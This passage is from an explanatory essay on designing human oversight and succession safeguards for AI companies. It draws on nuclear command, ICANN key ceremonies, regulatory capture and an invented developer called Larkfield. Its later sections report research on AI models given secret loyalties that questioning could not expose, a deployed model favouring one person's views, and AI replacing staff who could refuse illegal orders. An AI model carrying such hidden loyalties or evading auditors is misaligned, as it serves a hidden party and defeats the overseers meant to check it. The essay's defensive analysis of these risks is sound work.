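This solved the problem of loss by weakening the protection against takeover. Four people with the same employer now held enough credentials to meet the threshold of three. ICANN reduced the danger by using four separate custodians, streaming the ceremony and getting its board's approval, but it ultimately relied on outsiders to notice any misuse. Davies says the design had always allowed a ceremony without the minimum number of experts, but nobody had clearly defined when to use that option. An AI company should define when exceptions are allowed before it needs one, because a person who can declare an emergency may be able to bypass the approval rule.

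Davies describes undetected access as the main danger, since ICANN can replace a key it knows was stolen. But preparing a replacement takes time, because computers around the world must first add it to the keys they trust. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* reports that the current key, which staff created in April 2024, began signing on 11 October 2026. IANA plans to publish each new key about two years before its scheduled start, so that it could switch early in an emergency. However, its policy requires copies of every key at both sites before the key enters service, so an intruder with full access to one site might steal the replacement too.

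### Nuclear weapons

*On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Feaver, 2017) describes an "always/never dilemma". The United States wants its weapons to work whenever the president orders their use, even after a devastating attack, because an enemy who doubted this might strike first. It also wants to ensure that nobody ever uses one by accident or without authority. Measures that help with one aim can compromise the other.

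The United States has a 1-of-1 rule for the decision to use nuclear weapons. Only the president can authorise their use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Advisers can give their opinion, but they must then transmit the order. After the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, the FBI recovered his nuclear codes from a hospital bin, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*.

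The rules for handling the weapons are stricter. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires at least two certified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Wellerstein (2018) notes in *Two-man rule* that launching the Titan II missile required two people to turn keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

The people who turn the keys confirm that an order is authentic and should refuse an illegal one, but they don't decide whether it is wise. Similarly, two administrators who check the signature on a release order protect an AI company against forgery but not against a reckless chief executive. When counting approvers, an auditor should include only people who can reject the decision on its merits.

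A 1-of-1 rule fails if the president is dead or unreachable. One solution is to give commanders authority in advance, as Iran did with its provincial commanders. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers report that between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven US commanders had authority to launch nuclear weapons in some circumstances. Such a commander needs everything required to give a valid order, so could make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone further down. Feaver and Geers conclude that advance authority favours ensuring that weapons can always be used when properly ordered, at the expense of preventing unauthorised use and maintaining civilian control.

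An AI company has an easier choice because it doesn't need one action to meet both demands. An emergency stop mainly has to work every time, while model weights mainly must never be released without authorization. The company can therefore give these powers to different people under different rules.

US warheads also show how to make two safeguards more independent. Each warhead has two electrical barriers, and each barrier opens only to its own signal. A person must enter one signal, while the other depends on the weapon following its expected flight path, so a single mistake is unlikely to produce both. Two approvals of an AI model are weaker if both reviewers rely on the same test report, so one reviewer could run separate tests.

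Feaver warns that very tight controls can encourage people to find ways around them. Staff who can't do their jobs under the rules develop shortcuts that their superiors may not know about. If a company requires five signatures for routine work, employees may share credentials. One person could then give all five approvals, making the real value of k one.

### Whether more guards make a site safer

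After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted US nuclear facilities to hire more guards. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that this could make the facilities less secure. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists his three reasons:

- **Common-mode error:** an added component can cause the others to fail, as when a new guard is secretly working for the attackers.
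- **Social shirking:** people do less because they expect their colleagues to do the work.
- **Overcompensation:** people take more risks because they think the extra protection has made them safer.

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) examines Sagan's model of shirking. One guard working alone stops an attack 75 percent of the time, and each additional guard lowers every guard's chance of stopping it by 15 percentage points. If any one guard is enough to stop the attack, two guards succeed 84 percent of the time, four succeed 76 percent of the time, and six never succeed.

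Bunn doubted that guards would become completely useless in such a small group. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, total effectiveness climbs to about 92 percent with five guards and then declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it approaches 100 percent. Whether Sagan's warning holds therefore depends on how much people shirk, and Bunn knew of no public data on that. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but a simulation can't provide that data.

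Bunn also argued that larger groups have advantages. A site with very few guards may be unable to assign two people to every critical task. If three attackers face five guards and one guard is a traitor, the defenders are in serious trouble, but one traitor among 20 guards probably makes little difference.

Bunn's reply works less well for people who approve AI releases, because extra reviewers don't add strength the way extra guards do. Suppose one careful reviewer misses a dangerous fault 20 percent of the time. If three such reviewers must all approve, and their mistakes are independent, the fault gets through only 0.8 percent of the time. But if each relies on the other two and misses the fault 60 percent of the time, it gets through 21.6 percent of the time, slightly more often than with one reviewer.

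Bunn recommended measuring how guard forces of different sizes perform in exercises with mock attackers. An AI company could similarly test whether groups of three reviewers catch more planted faults than single reviewers do. If they don't, the company could ask each member to record a verdict before seeing the others', and run the test again before hiring a fourth reviewer.

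## Preventing takeover and planning for succession

Takeover is harder to detect than loss, because a body that serves the wrong person can keep meeting, signing approvals and publishing reports. Even well-informed people may disagree about whether a takeover has happened.

### Telling capture from disagreement

Researchers who study this problem in government regulators call it regulatory capture. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries obtain regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He later wrote that researchers should infer a law's real purpose from who gains and who loses by it, because its announced goals may have little to do with its effects.

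Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this method finds capture almost everywhere. Every rule helps some firms more than others, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them. One of their examples is a US limit on cotton dust in workplaces. Large firms stopped asking for changes once they had paid to comply, and the economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they liked the barrier the limit created for new competitors. But American political institutions make any rule hard to change, and the public may have supported this one.

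Carpenter and Moss would require anyone alleging capture to show three things:

- what the public interest requires, in terms specific enough that evidence could prove the claim wrong
- that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest
- that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Requiring intent excludes a regulator whose honest mistake pleases the industry. It also makes the test very hard to meet. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* points out that Carpenter and Moss themselves doubt that any case meets it without controversy. The closest case they can find is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the US airline industry.

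Such a strict test is better for establishing capture than for flagging possible capture. Carpenter and Moss compare capture to a murder inquiry in which witnesses saw the victim argue with his son a few days earlier. The argument makes the son a suspect but is not enough to convict him. A defender of oversight can likewise act on a suspicion if the response is easy and reversible, such as asking a second evaluator to repeat a review, but abolishing the agency would require much better evidence.

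Even proven capture doesn't always justify abolition. Suppose an agency's rules prevent 100 units of harm and cost 40. If industry influence cuts the harm prevented to 70, the rules still do 30 units of net good, which Carpenter and Moss call weak capture. If it cuts the harm prevented to 30, the capture is strong, because the public would be better off without the rules. Carpenter and Moss suspect strong capture is far less common. For AI oversight, the calculation should include false reassurance, because customers may stop doing their own checks once an official body has approved a model.

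An auditor would have to adapt the test to use it on a company's safety committee. The beneficiary may be an executive rather than an industry, and the committee's conduct is easier to check against its written mandate than against the public interest. Suppose the mandate requires members to read each release's test results before voting. If they approve three releases without the results after the chief executive asks them to hurry, the auditor has evidence that they departed from the mandate, who caused it and who gained. Outvoting a worried colleague after reading the results would be ordinary disagreement.

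### When staff can no longer refuse

A leader who controls every committee still needs people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse, work slowly or tell outsiders. OpenAI's employees showed how much power this gives them in 2023, when their threat to leave helped reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. Leaders have to earn and keep the loyalty of soldiers, officials and engineers. If AI systems could do the same work, a leader could replace these people with systems that simply obey. The three researchers describe three dangers:

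- **Singular loyalty:** AI systems openly put the orders of one person or a small group first. A president might demand this of all the AI systems in government.
- **Secret loyalty:** a system appears to serve its users or its institution, but covertly advances somebody else's interests.
- **Exclusive access:** a few people can use far more capable AI than anyone else, so nobody can match their planning or check their work.

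These dangers reinforce one another. If obedient AI systems replaced a company's engineers, no employee would be there to notice the chief executive giving the next model a secret loyalty. Outside auditors with weaker AI might miss it too.

Replacing employees with copies of one AI model can also weaken the check that comes from people refusing illegal orders. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 employees, each with a 10 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. Twenty copies of a model with the same 10 percent chance of refusing would probably all react alike, so the chance that at least one refuses would stay near 10 percent. Developers could train a model to refuse more reliably than a frightened employee would, but the check would then depend on whoever controls the training.

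AI companies have already delegated much of their research to AI. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) distinguish between doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. At Anthropic, AI agents led 26 percent of AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Its automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. People still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about AI systems with harmful goals of their own, but the same delegation also reduces the number of people who could refuse a human leader's orders.

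There is already some experimental evidence that AI models can be given secret loyalties. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes work in which Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained versions of the open model Qwen-2.5 to favour a particular person or organisation under narrow conditions. Auditors who could only question the models failed to tell them from normal ones. Direct questioning never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its broad structure.

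A model can also favour someone without anybody planning it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that a model in public use systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Its developer, xAI, said the behaviour was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it.

### Safeguards against AI loyalty, and the objections

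Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose different safeguards for each danger. To prevent singular loyalty, developers would train AI systems to follow the law, and militaries would divide control of autonomous weapons among several officials. To prevent secret loyalty, separate teams would run different stages of a model's development, and outside auditors would examine the model's internal workings, training data and training code. The developer would also store a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several places to reveal later tampering. To prevent exclusive access, companies would share their most capable systems with auditors, government bodies and legislators from all major parties.

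The three researchers accept that a leader powerful enough to misuse AI could also remove the safeguards. But they argue that some safeguards, such as the terms of a contract between a company and a government, need both sides' consent to change. They also think many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so safeguards that a determined leader could remove may still prevent most attempts.

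An army of AIs trained to follow the law strictly might also prevent changes that later generations would welcome. Daniel Filan, the interviewer in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, raised this problem, pointing out that the United States began by breaking away from Britain illegally. Davidson agreed that even a carefully written rule might fix too much in place. He added that a country with an automated army can't avoid the question, because its machines will do something in a constitutional crisis even if no one has decided what they should do.

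Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent but called the number "very made up". The estimate is a reason to take precautions, but it should not be used to calculate how much to spend on them.

A later essay is more optimistic about secret loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives five reasons why it should be easier to defend against than harmful goals that emerge by accident during training:

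- Defenders may be able to install loyalties in test models themselves and learn what traces this leaves.
- The culprit will probably have to instruct an AI researcher in ordinary language, and those instructions may survive in chat logs.
- Models from different companies are unlikely to be loyal to the same person, so they can check one another.
- Catching the culprit makes it much harder for that person to try again.
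- Only a limited number of people could plausibly benefit. The essay suggests about 25 leading suspects, or 500 to 2,000 people if the list includes every insider with access.

Two of these reasons are weaker than they look. According to the essay itself, company leaders are among the most likely culprits, and senior executives can bypass monitoring, in which case their instructions might never reach the logs. An auditor can at least find out whether any executive is exempt from logging. The essay also predicts that one company will probably pull far ahead of the others, which would leave no equally capable model to check its work.

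Another proposal is to let AI systems refuse requests, as people do. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a passage telling Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

This would restore some of the protection that human refusal provides, but Anthropic writes the constitution and can change it. An essay in Lawfare objects that a constitution normally limits a ruler's power, and Anthropic's does not set out to do that. Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is too early to make the text hard to amend because it will need corrections. Anthropic could keep that flexibility and still tell outsiders promptly when it changes the passage on power.

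### Protecting overseers from replacement and isolation

Human overseers can be useful only if the people they supervise can't easily replace them or keep them uninformed. Staggered terms slow replacement. If a five-member committee's terms all end on the same day, an appointer can replace every member at once. With five-year terms and one term expiring each year, replacing a majority takes between two and three years. But a committee already under the wrong control takes just as long to repair. Staggering fails if the appointer can dismiss members early, as the president can now dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission.

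If different people appoint a body's members, no one person can choose a majority, though members who see themselves as delegates of rival camps may deadlock. Congress can still set regulators' voting rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a supermajority, so that an agency could act only with at least one minority-party member's consent. It warns that the agency might then act slowly or not at all. A president could also dismiss the minority's members. If the supermajority were calculated from all seats, including vacant ones, the agency would then be unable to act. This would prevent it from making bad rules but not from neglecting its work.

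Requiring a stated cause for dismissal gives the overseer something to contest. Lisa Cook, the Federal Reserve governor who kept her post during her lawsuit, had a specific allegation to answer. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* reports that President Trump's letter said she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements. A company can put a similar rule in a safety officer's contract and publish the reason for any dismissal so that directors and regulators can judge it. However, the rule makes incompetent officers harder to remove, and a public accusation can ruin an innocent person.

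Protected whistleblowing helps when employees know about a problem that managers are hiding. Staff need protection from retaliation and a secure channel to someone outside the management chain. The company will have to investigate some false complaints and may lose some secrets. If AI has replaced the staff, there may be nobody left to report a problem, so Davidson and his co-authors also want AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. False alarms could make these alerts useless. If a system checks 10 million requests a week and wrongly reports one in 100,000, it will send 100 false alarms, and the recipients may soon stop reading them.

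With outside evaluators, overseers don't have to rely only on what the company chooses to show them. The evaluators' access should come from a law or contract that the executive under review can't cancel. It should also go beyond conversations with the model, since these didn't reveal the loyalties in the Qwen experiment. But every evaluator's account is another credential that a thief could steal. Having evaluators work on the company's premises reduces that risk, but it lets the company decide who can enter.

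Finally, the company's systems should automatically notify the directors, the evaluators and any relevant regulator when an overseer loses a post or an important permission. The notice shouldn't depend on whoever ordered the removal to send it, as the notice to Congress about inspectors general did. Automatic notices will also disclose ordinary resignations, which some people would rather keep private. To keep the notices from being ignored, one recipient should have to speak to the overseer within two days, and the company shouldn't approve any releases until they have spoken.

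### Passing authority to a successor

Even an overseer whom nobody can dismiss may fall ill, so each important post needs at least one named deputy, and preferably two in a fixed order. The people who chose the overseer should also choose the deputies. If a manager under review chose them, that manager could gain control of the post whenever the overseer went on leave. Deputies cost money and need regular practice, and some will resent having responsibility without the title.

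Authority should pass by a rule that doesn't require anyone to interpret the situation. For example, a deputy could order a pause if the safety officer hasn't answered for 30 minutes, and take over the officer's other duties after 24 hours. The deputy's login permissions should change at the same moment as their authority. The rule also needs to set when that authority ends, because otherwise two people may give conflicting orders. Iran took the same risk when it delegated authority to provincial commanders.

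A successor also needs to know what the previous overseer was worried about. Minutes usually record decisions, but the most useful document may be a short list of unresolved concerns, with the evidence for each and the date of its next review. The list would make it harder for a manager to drop a concern when the overseer leaves. It will be sensitive, so the directors should hold a copy and limit who can read it.

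The safe default for an empty seat is to keep existing restrictions in force, let nobody approve a new release or weaken a safeguard, and still let the deputy order a pause. This removes a manager's incentive to leave the seat vacant. But it also lets anyone who can block appointments hold up the company's products, and it could delay urgent repairs. The rules should therefore allow changes that only restore or strengthen a safeguard, and let another appointer fill the seat after a deadline.

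Emergency powers should have an expiry date. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that leaders may use a crisis to introduce loyal AI systems with little scrutiny. A company could let emergency powers lapse after 72 hours unless people who didn't invoke them vote to renew them. It could also forbid using these powers to dismiss overseers or change voting rules. The powers might lapse during a real emergency. To limit the damage, control of any pause already in force should pass to the group that decides on restarts.

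### Running drills

A succession plan can look complete and still fail because a deputy's password has expired. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that a designated team try to get past an AI company's safeguards in a realistic setting. Companies need similar drills to test what happens when a key person is lost and a deputy has to take over. An independent director should approve each drill, and the organisers should use a test system so that no mistake can affect the public. They also need a way to call off the drill if a real emergency begins.

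In one drill, the organisers choose two roles and tell the people in them not to work or answer questions for a day. Ten important roles make 45 possible pairs, so testing one pair a month would take almost four years. The company should start with pairs that share a duty, because those are the most likely to form a cut set.

Another drill revokes a key that staff use every week, so they have to replace it and everything that depends on it. A third sends a forged order, such as a message in the chief executive's name telling an administrator to switch off a monitor on the test system. Some drills should use a genuine urgent order instead, because staff who refuse every unusual instruction would catch all the forgeries but would also fail to act on real orders in an emergency.

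For each drill, the organisers record how long it took to detect the problem, decide what to do and restore oversight. Slow detection suggests poor alerts, a slow decision suggests that nobody knew who was in charge, and slow recovery suggests that the right people lacked access or skills.

Catching a few forged orders in drills proves little about how reliable staff are. Staff who miss 20 percent of forged orders would still catch five in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Drills also interrupt work, and people who expect them may dismiss a real attack as another exercise. Staff should therefore treat every suspicious event as real until the organisers tell them it is a drill.

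### Repairing an invented developer

At Larkfield, an invented AI developer, the founder is the chief executive and controls most of the shareholder votes. Only the safety officer can order a pause, and only one administrator can carry it out. The founder appoints the three managers who vote on releases. Two votes are enough to approve a release, and it also goes ahead if the managers don't meet within five days. The outside evaluator uses an account that the founder can close.

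Pausing a model requires both the officer and the administrator, so each is a single point of failure. If each is available 90 percent of the time, independently of the other, Larkfield can pause a model only 81 percent of the time. The founder can force a release by replacing the managers or by keeping them from meeting.

Larkfield first gives the officer and the administrator two deputies each, which raises the chance that both jobs have someone available to (1 − 0.1³)², or 99.8 percent. Larkfield also gives the evaluator access under a contract that only the independent directors can end, and changes the default so that a missed meeting blocks a release.

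Larkfield's first plan for the release panel has five seats and requires three votes. The founder chooses two members, the independent directors two and a university one. But the founder has enough shares to replace the directors, and so effectively controls who fills four of the seats. In the revised plan, the founder and the directors choose one member each, the university two and Larkfield's insurer one. The insurer would pay for an accident, so it has a reason to choose someone careful. Members serve fixed, staggered terms, so changing insurers doesn't remove the insurer's member.

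The founder could still use the shareholder votes to abolish the panel. Larkfield therefore agrees in contracts with its insurer and largest customers to keep the panel, and they automatically receive notice of any change to it. The founder could break those contracts, but the insurer and customers would know.

Larkfield runs the same three drills before and after the repair. The times in the table are also invented and are measured from the start of each drill.

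| Drill | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Officer and administrator absent when a test model needs a pause | Detected in 2 hours, decided in 9, recovered in 24, when both returned | Detected in 10 minutes, decided in 20, recovered in 35 |
| Key for signing releases revoked | Detected in 3 hours, decided in 5, recovered in 31 | Detected in 5 minutes, decided in 15, recovered in 4 hours |
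| Forged order to switch off a monitor | Never detected, and staff obeyed within 20 minutes | Detected in 15 minutes, decided in 25, recovered in 1 hour |

Because of the repair, approving a release now takes nine days instead of three, and Larkfield has to pay the panel and train four deputies. Replacing the key still takes four hours because the spare signing device is in another city. The company could buy a third device, but it would have to guard that one too.

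### Signs of decay

Even a well-designed arrangement can weaken gradually, with a plausible excuse at every step, so the most useful warning signs are ones an auditor can count.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A seat stays vacant past its deadline | Few people are qualified | Whether the appointer has rejected suitable candidates |
| Managers waive reviews | A security fix was urgent | Whether anyone did the review afterwards |
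| Exceptions have no written reason | Staff were busy | Who asked for them and who gained |
| Reviewers approve almost everything quickly | Submissions have improved | Whether reviewers catch planted faults |
| Evaluators get less time or an older model | The new model isn't ready | Whether customers received it first |
| An acting head stays for months | The search is slow | Whether the acting head can refuse a release |
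| The same fault appears in successive drills | The repair is expensive | Who decided to accept the risk |

Rapid approval deserves particular attention where AI agents produce more work than people can check. Pistillo and colleagues quote a developer's warning that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

Counts of exceptions should be reported alongside the total number of cases. Five waived reviews in a quarter are alarming if there were ten reviews, but much less so if there were 500. The auditor should also check whether the exceptions cluster around one executive or one profitable product, since a company-wide average could hide this.

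The company should decide in advance what will trigger an outside investigation, such as a vacancy of more than 60 days or two unexplained exceptions in a quarter. If managers choose the threshold after seeing the figures, they can set it just high enough to avoid an investigation.
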